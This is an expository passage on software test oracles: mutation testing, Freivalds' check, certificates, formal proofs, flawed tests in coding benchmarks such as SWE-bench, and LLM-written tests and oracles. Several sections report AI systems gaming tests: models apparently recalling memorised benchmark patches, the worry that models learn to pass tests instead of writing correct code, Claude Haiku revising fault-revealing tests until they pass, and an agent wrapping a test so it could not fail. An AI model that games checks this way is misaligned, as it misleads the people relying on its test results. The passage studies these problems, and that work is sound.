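The last change is harmless, because every tied route has the same length. A copy with such a change is an *equivalent mutant*, and no test should reject it. The tester has to leave it out of the count, but no program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so somebody often has to inspect the copies that pass the tests. Without the equivalent mutant, the three checks score one out of three, zero out of three and three out of three.

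A real mutant can survive because no test input triggers the fault, or because the oracle accepts the wrong output. Du and colleagues found that better inputs helped with the first problem and a lower tolerance helped with the second. Counting which lines the tests run would reveal neither problem, since a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong answer, or produce one that the oracle accepts.

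If the tests catch 98% of the mutants and find nothing wrong with the original program, they would probably have caught a fault resembling the planted ones. Real faults may not resemble them, however. DeMillo and colleagues assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests sensitive to small faults will usually catch large ones too. Neither assumption covers a programmer who has misunderstood the task. A tester who shares the misunderstanding can write tests that the wrong program passes, even though they catch all of its mutants.

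### Checking a matrix product

For some tasks, a tester can quickly check whether a particular answer is right, rather than only estimate how often the program fails. One example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the usual method, multiplying two matrices, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster way to check the result.

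Suppose a program claims that C is the product of A and B. The checker does the following:

1. Choose a random list r of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two results differ.

If C is correct, the results always match. Now take an example where it isn't. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

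| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the lists expose the error, and at least half do so for any wrong C. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. If the other entries of r stay fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by a non-zero amount, so entry i can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The checker therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2.

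Each new trial with a fresh list halves this limit, so after 20 trials it is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the large tables, 20 trials take about six billion multiplications, less than 1% of the work of computing the product.

Unlike the limit from the 3/n rule, this one does not depend on how the inputs arise. Only the checker's choice of r is random, so the guarantee holds for every pair of matrices, including a pair that an attacker picked, and even for a program that is nearly always wrong. The checker must choose r after the program returns its answer, because a program that had access to r beforehand could return a wrong C that passes. The guarantee also requires exact arithmetic. With rounded fractional numbers, the checker has to allow a tolerance, and an error smaller than that can go undetected.

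### A relation with a proved bound

Most metamorphic relations come without any theorem about what a pass means. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved one for a very simple relation. Take a program f that multiplies a number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keeps the last three digits. If all additions also keep only the last three digits, a correct program satisfies

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

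for every x and y. For instance, f(400) is 800 and f(700) is 900, which add up to 700 after the leading digit is dropped. The sum of the inputs becomes 100, and f(100) is also 700.

A function is *linear* if it satisfies the relation for every x and y. Let δ be the probability that the relation fails for a random x and y. By the theorem, if δ is less than 2/9, some linear function agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of all inputs. If 300 random pairs all pass, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that δ is below 1%, and therefore that f differs from some linear function on at most 2% of inputs.

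The linear function may still be the wrong one. A program that multiplies by 14 passes every time, just as version A of the route program passes the tripling check. The tester can catch this error by also checking, for random x, that f(x + 1) − f(x) is 7. If a program passes enough tests of both kinds, it must multiply by 7 on nearly all inputs.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to get the right answer on the remaining inputs. To calculate 7 times x, pick a random number r and return f(x + r) − f(r). Each of x + r and r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. If f is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, the chance that either output is wrong is at most 4%, even if f(x) itself is wrong. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The test inputs therefore don't have to resemble the ones that come up in practice.

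This works because adding a random number turns any input into a random one, and the original answer can still be recovered. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found similar tests for other arithmetic programs, but nobody knows how to randomise a C program or a road map in the same way.

### A certificate for the route program

Road maps allow a different guarantee. The program can supply a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes its answer easy to check. For the route program, the certificate is a number for each town that meets two conditions:

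- Along any road, the number rises by no more than the length of the road.
- The destination's number minus the start's number equals the claimed length.

On the map of P, Q and R, the numbers 0 for P, 3 for R and 7 for Q work. The number rises by 3 along the 3 km road from P to R, by 4 along the 4 km road from R to Q, and by 7 along the direct 10 km road from P to Q. The numbers for P and Q differ by 7, as claimed.

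Along any route from P to Q, the numbers rise from 0 to 7, and they can't rise by more than the route's length, so no route is shorter than 7 km. As in the property-based test of this program, the checker must also confirm that the returned route follows real roads and has the claimed length. Otherwise a program could wrongly claim 5 km and supply the numbers 0, 1 and 5, which satisfy both conditions.

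Neither faulty version can produce a certificate for its answer on this map, so the checker can reject both answers without being given the right one. Version A returns 14 km, so Q's number would have to be 14 higher than P's. But the numbers can rise by at most 3 from P to R and 4 from R to Q, or 7 in all. Version B's 10 km is impossible for the same reason.

A certificate always exists for a correct answer. The true shortest distances from the start can serve as one, with any unreachable town given the largest of them. The checker looks at each road once, so it can handle a map with millions of roads. It can also check every answer the program gives in use, including one on an input that triggers a secret fault. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how the program found the numbers. If the certificate fails the check, the user knows not to rely on the answer.

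A logic solver's satisfying assignments and proofs of unsatisfiability are also certificates. However, the proofs can be huge, and many other programs have no known practical certificate. An epidemic forecast, for example, comes with nothing a user could check this way.

### What a formal proof adds

A certificate establishes one answer at a time, but a *formal proof* about a program can establish a property for every input at once, because it is based on the program's instructions rather than on example runs. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. If the program violated the property for even one secret value among 2⁶⁴, the proof would fail at that case.

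Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic and the company Theorem published in October 2026. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, and already had harnesses. The researchers restated what each fuzz test was looking for as a mathematical property, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds in data. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

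No fuzzer could try all those inputs, as eight bytes alone have 2⁶⁴ possible values. Trying to prove the property also exposed bugs that fuzzing had missed. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs come to about 180 million lines. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude, but people do have to read the property and the description of the machine, and trust Rocq itself.

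The property here is only an implicit oracle, so versions A and B of the route program could both have such proofs. The guarantee also holds only for the machine the researchers described, which runs one thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. OpenNET notes that the proofs also leave out libraries loaded at runtime and faulty hardware.

A proof about C source code holds for the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and GCC and LLVM have both had many miscompilations. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to prove properties of the binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. But a proof about one binary doesn't carry over to another. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, so they run different instructions from the RISC-V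 versions that Anthropic and Theorem examined. Leip announced what the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary x86 Linux program, including its standard C library. Leip also says that x86 is notably harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V.

Code outside the proof can still fail. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,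 is optimistic about these methods but finds little reassurance in the phrase "formally verified", because people use it to mean very different things.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in stating what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. A proof shows only that a program matches its formal specification, so version B has a valid proof if the specification defines the correct route as the one with the fewest roads.

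Testing can help find such mistakes, because a formal model that a computer can run can also serve as a reference program. As part of the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal model of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the new interpreter against CPython itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. OpenNET reports that the results matched 99.95% of the time, which leaves roughly 850 mismatches, all known edge cases.

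## How far have weak tests misled coding benchmarks?

A coding benchmark is a collection of programming tasks for comparing models. For each task, the model writes code from a description, and the benchmark runs the code on tests the model has not seen. The code usually has to pass every test to count as correct, and the model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. The tests are therefore the oracle. Tests that miss faults make the score too high, and tests that reject correct programs make it too low. KernelBench has both problems, and so do the best-known benchmarks for general programming.

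### HumanEval and EvalPlus

HumanEval, released in 2021, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe EvalPlus, a system that raised the average to 764.1. For each task it works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads a reference solution and some existing tests, and suggests about 30 difficult inputs.
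2. A program mutates these inputs to make about 1,000 more. It might add 1 to a number, or remove or repeat an item in a list.
3. EvalPlus discards inputs that break the task's preconditions, which the researchers wrote by hand for 83 of the tasks.
4. It runs the model's program and the reference solution on the remaining inputs and compares the outputs.

Nearly every score fell when Liu and colleagues retested 26 models, and some models changed places:

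| Model | HumanEval | With the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

One of the tasks asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, in order and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the shared items and sorted them, but then turned the result into a set, and Python sets do not preserve order. The first two rows below are HumanEval's own tests, and the third is from EvalPlus:

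| Input lists | Correct output | ChatGPT's program |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The program passed the first two by luck. Python's standard interpreter gives a small set eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder when divided by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first.

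The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per task that worked almost as well as the full set, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them. When they selected tests only to run the same branches of the reference code as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so most of the wrong programs still passed. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on tests selected to catch the same planted faults, as in mutation analysis, and 78.7% on tests selected to catch other models' wrong programs.

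EvalPlus can be no more accurate than its reference solutions. Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, including 10 with faulty logic. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's tests for that task exposed the mistake.

### Tests from real projects

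SWE-bench, released in 2023, sets larger tasks. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from the history of one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a feature, and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. It then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench runs two kinds of test on the result:

- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once somebody has dealt with the issue;
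- tests that passed on the old code and should still pass.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own patch. When applied to other patches, the tests may miss mistakes that the developers didn't make, or require details of the developers' solution that the issue never mentions.

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. It then released a separate benchmark of 500 tasks that passed the review (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). A smaller selection, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks.

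### Wrong patches that passed

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined by hand 251 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. GPT-4 had written them using an agent system called SWE-agent. The researchers compared each patch with the developers' own and judged 78 (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place. For another 82, the solution was already in the issue or its comments.

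SWE-Bench+ reports that the true score of SWE-agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench was 3.97%, not 12.47%. Weak tests explain less than half of that drop. The original score counted 286 patches. Removing the 78 that passed only because of weak tests lowers the score by 3.4 points. Another 35 were excluded because their logs did not confirm that every test had passed, which accounts for 1.5 points. The remaining 3.6 points come from 82 patches for issues where the report or comments gave away the solution, and many of those patches may be good code.

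Some of the human judgements are also doubtful. One patch labelled incorrect reverses a dictionary's keys, and the developers' patch reverses the dictionary itself. In current versions of Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches may be equivalent.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated most of the checking. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and a tool ran them on both the model's patch and the developers' patch. This is differential testing with the developers' patch as the reference program. When the results differed, two researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The study found 36 tasks with tests that were too weak in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

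One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had data missing from both. One accepted patch removed the missing values from each input separately and reported an error if the inputs then had different lengths, so it failed when data was missing only from x.

UTBoost also corrected a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results from its logs. SWE-bench had misread the names of some tests in more than half of the tasks. In one case, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With the new tests and this correction, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted, but no agent's score fell by as much as three points. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 45 agents changed rank, partly because many of the scores had been close together. The leader dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and the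 runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own patch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of the developers' tests for each project on 877 accepted patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

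They then built PatchDiff, which asks a language model for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand:

- 22 were wrong. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points as "imaginary" when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The model's patch simply skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points that really were imaginary.
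- 4 were correct.
- 51 were impossible to judge, because the issue did not specify the behaviour on which the patches differed. One issue asked for a way to save a Matplotlib figure to a file without an error. After reloading, the figure's drawing surface was available with the developers' patch but not with the model's. Nobody had said which was right.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about six points. Their estimate counts none of the undecidable patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. More testing could not narrow this range, because the specification is missing.

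*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the harshest re-evaluation. Its system first writes tests for code that the original tests never run. It then has a language model write patches that are wrong but still pass, and adds tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

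Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. One Django issue asked developers to pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. SWE-ABS tested numeric passwords, which failed 25 patches that did not convert the password to text first, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 53 of the 500 tasks initially had new tests tied to the developers' particular solution. The SWE-ABS researchers revised or removed those tests before calculating their results, but the 19.8% still depends on which behaviour the new tests require.

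| Re-evaluation | Accepted patches | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | 11% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the agents, tasks and definitions of "wrong" differ.

### Correct patches that failed

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the opposite error. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

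- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the issue did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. A model that solved the problem without using that name failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One SymPy patch had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

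OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks were flawed, which is at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original patches, which are public and had probably been in the models' training data. A higher score could therefore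 mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had similar faults

SWE-bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. They need larger changes than SWE-bench Verified's tasks, but their tests also come from project histories. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, made with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. Another task's tests could reject a correct solution. They came from a version of the project with a bug that its developers later fixed, so they required "3 is not one of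 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro that began with an automated search for suspicious tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published the post on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

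OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming another benchmark, and asked for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it has a setup for running 484 of the benchmark's tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) instead filters existing tasks. It starts with 1,144 from SWE-bench Pro and two other collections, and keeps 619 after removing those that have poor tests or are too easy. It uses them to measure whether a model's tests can distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

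### Stronger tests for competition problems

Competition problems seem easier to test because websites have collected many programs for each problem and judged them right or wrong. A good test should pass the accepted programs and fail the others. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, write tests consisting of an input and an expected output. On 114 problems, the researchers compared the expected outputs with those of three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three agreed. The outputs matched 28% of the time for one model and 50% for the other.

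A common workaround is to keep the model's input and calculate the output with one accepted program. This can cause false alarms if the input breaks the problem's rules, such as an empty list when only non-empty lists are allowed.

Liang and colleagues measured how much this distorts results. They compared asking a model once for test inputs with a method that also mutated those inputs. When one accepted program was used to judge the results, mutation raised the share of wrong submissions detected by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. They then ran the same tests on the other accepted programs and removed any test on which the programs disagreed. The gain shrank to about 2 points on the 114 problems and disappeared on another 142. Asking the model three separate times outperformed mutation by 6 to 19 points.

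An input can be valid even when accepted programs give different outputs for it. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the removed inputs, and Liang and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that about 94% of such inputs are invalid and nearly 4% are valid. In the valid cases, one of the accepted programs may have a fault that the website's tests missed.

### The argument for proofs

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, think that adding more tests will never be enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

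1. Researchers have repeatedly strengthened benchmarks, and each time they have found more wrong programs that passed the old tests.
2. Random tests usually miss rare faults.
3. However many tests there are, some program passes all of them and fails on another input.
4. Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, so models may learn to write code that passes tests instead of code that is correct.
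5. A proof can cover every input, and a computer can check it. Benchmarks should therefore include tasks that come with a formal specification and require a proof that the code meets it.

The point about finite tests is true, but it does not show how often models' programs actually contain such faults. The paper's main experiment does not show this either. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote short functions in Lean for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. If a function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove it wrong. The results for Claude were:

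| Outcome | Verina | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, but nothing proved | 113 | 59 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 61 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 |

Neither model proved any program that passed the tests wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct, but object that a user has no proof of this. A better prover would leave fewer programs unproved, and by October 2026 Claude was writing proofs about whole open-source libraries.

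They also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench projects, chosen from about twenty attempts. One bug was in a SymPy function that lists the ways to rearrange a list so that nothing stays in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], where nothing has moved, because this differs from the sorted copy, [0, 1], in both positions. The repaired code satisfies the specification, which requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list in every position, but the faulty code does not.

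But a function that rejects every rearrangement also satisfies this specification. Amrollahi and colleagues point this out and say they deliberately specified only what the bug violated. A benchmark that used this specification alone would accept a useless program if it came with a valid proof. Specifications can also describe the wrong behaviour, or they can assume a condition that no input meets, which lets any program satisfy them.

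Amrollahi and colleagues reply that specifications are easier to review than tests. Reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures what people want, but its meaning in Lean is exact. They propose that experts review each specification once, before anyone uses the benchmark. They still want to keep tests, and agree that better ones would close many of the gaps.

But reviewers can still miss mistakes in a precise specification. HumanEval's reference solutions were precise too, and 18 of them had defects. A formal specification also has to settle questions that an issue leaves open. For the Matplotlib figure, the specification's author would have to decide whether the drawing surface must be available after reloading. If the specification required this but the model wasn't given that requirement, the benchmark would reject a reasonable patch, just as an overly strict test does.

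## Can language models supply the missing oracle?

A language model can write a test in seconds, including the expected result, but the usefulness of that result depends on where the model got it. Suppose a tester gives a model the code of version B, the route program that minimises the number of roads, and asks for a test. The model can work through the code on the map of P, Q and R, see that it returns the direct road, and write a test that expects 10 km, which version B passes. If a programmer later fixes the program so that it returns 7 km, the test will fail even though the new answer is correct.

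Older test generators have this flaw by design. EvoSuite, a tool for Java, runs a program and records its outputs as the expected ones. Its tests are useful for *regression testing*, which checks that later changes haven't altered what a program does, but they can't show that the program was right in the first place. A language model might do better, because it can also use names, comments and similar code in its training data to infer what a program is meant to do. But according to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% of the model-based methods for writing oracles put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% documentation.

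### Actual and expected behaviour

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how much the code sways a model's judgement. They took tests from 24 Java projects and asked models whether the assertion at the end of each test was correct. In one comparison the assertion was always correct, but the researchers had planted a fault in some of the code. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would do equally well with and without the fault. GPT-5-mini did not:

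| What the model was given | Accuracy with correct code | Accuracy with faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| The function and the test | 80.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus documentation | 82.8% | 64.1% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 92.5% | 65.4% |

With the full class, four older models also lost 7 to 16 points when the code was faulty. When asked to explain one rejection, a model gave −2 as the function's expected return value, a value it had derived from the faulty code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs made little difference.

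GPT-5-mini still accepted about two thirds of the correct assertions that contradicted the code. The test contained only correct assertions, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, although GPT-5-mini may often have recognised the intended behaviour. There is stronger evidence that models infer intended behaviour from the names in tests. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced descriptive names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points.

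The researchers also had models write assertions, and between 62% and 77% of these passed when the models were given the full class. But the researchers ran the assertions only on correct code, where a model that copies the program's behaviour gets the right answer.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, ran generated tests on both faulty and correct code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose with a test when it was also shown the correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then saw only the old code and the faulty new code, and wrote a test for the change. The table gives the range across the three libraries:

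| Effect of the test | On faulty code | On correct code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the fault in | Passes | Fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Misses the fault | Passes | Passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Is invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the generated test asserted that the error would occur.

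The procedure favours tests that pass on the faulty code. Haiku could revise each test over six turns until it passed, so a test that revealed the fault survived only if Haiku failed to "repair" it. Many test generators also revise tests until they pass, but they would have discarded the tests that still revealed the fault. A model asked to look for faults might do much better.

After as many as 49 later changes to the library, 83–91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. Nearly all the others no longer did, because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. In Qiskit and pandas, the developers' own tests later caught fewer than 8% of the faults.

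### Where the expected behaviour comes from

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies and sorted them by what a tester could point to in defence of a verdict. The middle column below applies their seven sources to version B's answer of 10 km:

| Source | Verdict on 10 km | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A written description, such as documentation or requirements | Wrong, if it asks for the shortest length | 35 |
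| The current code or its tests | Right, because the code returns it | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Depends on what the model takes "shortest" to mean | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies | Depends on the person | 7 |
| Another program | Wrong, if the other program is the exhaustive search | 5 |
| An earlier version | Right, if that version had the same fault | 2 |
| Signs of failure such as crashes | Acceptable, because nothing crashed | 0 |

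The last row is empty partly because the review covered only oracles that a model helps to supply, and detecting a crash doesn't require a model.

A scientific or mathematical theory can fall into either of two rows, depending on where the model gets it. If the tester gives the model a textbook definition, the oracle is based on a written description that anyone can inspect. When the model recalls the theory from its training instead, the oracle depends on the model's own knowledge, and a tester who doubts the verdict has no written description to consult.

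Mughal and Bilal argue that the source of a verdict limits how far anyone should trust it. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates for each source. They also accept that a bad specification can be less reliable than a good reference program. The studies do little to settle the matter. In 52 of them, researchers compared the generated oracles with known correct ones, while only 13 used planted faults to test what the oracles would catch. An assertion can closely resemble the developer's and still miss a fault. Weak or missing assertions came up as a problem in 38 studies, and overly strict ones in 11.

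### From single assertions to properties

TOGA, from 2022, was an early attempt to use neural networks to complete tests that EvoSuite had started. It used two networks based on CodeBERT, a small language model for code. The first predicted whether the test should end in an error. If it predicted no error, fixed rules listed possible assertions and the second network picked the most likely one. Konstantinou and colleagues note that later evaluations found TOGA raised many false alarms. Its successor, TOGLL, had a larger model write the assertion directly. TOGLL produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA, but about 25% of its assertions were false alarms.

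Other researchers looked for the intention in prose. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) describes AugmenTest, which has a model infer the intention from documentation and developers' comments. Work on nl2postcond turns a prose description into a *postcondition*, a check on a function's result that a computer can run. For the route program, one postcondition is that the stated length equals the total length of the roads on the route.

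Postconditions and properties are more practical to ask for than expected outputs because the model doesn't have to calculate the answer. Small models are bad at that calculation. Liang and colleagues asked two of them for up to three tests per competition problem. Every test had a valid input and the right output in only 2.5% of one model's sets and 5.1% of the other's.

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) gave models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. In their two-step method, the model first listed up to five properties and then wrote a test for each. With GPT-4, their best model, about 42% of the tests ran without an error and passed. The tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties. The model never ran its tests, so it could not correct even simple mistakes.

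### An agent that tests Python packages

The agent that Maaz and colleagues built in 2025 does run its tests. It consists of a long prompt for Claude Code, with six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a function, a file or a whole module.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code or documentation clearly supports, and look at how other code calls the target to learn which inputs it should accept.
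4. Write the properties as tests for Hypothesis.
5. Run the tests. If one fails, decide whether it has found a bug or raised a false alarm, and in the second case go back to step 4. If one passes, check that it tests something worthwhile.
6. Report any bug that seems genuine, with a short program that reproduces it and, if possible, a fix.

Step 5 matters even for tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a run in which the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that caught any error, so the test could not fail. The agent removed the wrapping and found a bug.

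Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and, after discussion, judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be worth reporting to the developers. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the valid share is 42% to 70%.

The 56% probably overstates the share of valid reports among all 984, because the researchers drew their sample from the top 80% after Claude had scored every report. If none of the bottom 20% were valid, the overall share would be about 45%, and each valid bug would have cost about $12.40 instead of the $9.93 that Maaz and colleagues calculate. Neither cost includes the time people spend sorting the reports.

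The two reviewers also often disagreed at first. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a behaviour was a bug was therefore hard for people too, and the 56% depends on how the reviewers settled their differences.

Ranking the reports helped. The researchers used lessons from the first review to write a stricter scoring guide, and Claude gave 21 reports full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

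### A negative sample and a Monday Easter

The agent's best-known find is a bug in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. NumPy can draw random samples from the Wald distribution, which by definition produces only positive numbers. The agent used this definition as a partial oracle by testing whether every sample was at least zero, and some were negative. The code subtracted two nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error could be larger than the true difference.

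The agent found the fault, but the fix it proposed was wrong. The researchers wrote their own, which cut the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's developers accepted it.

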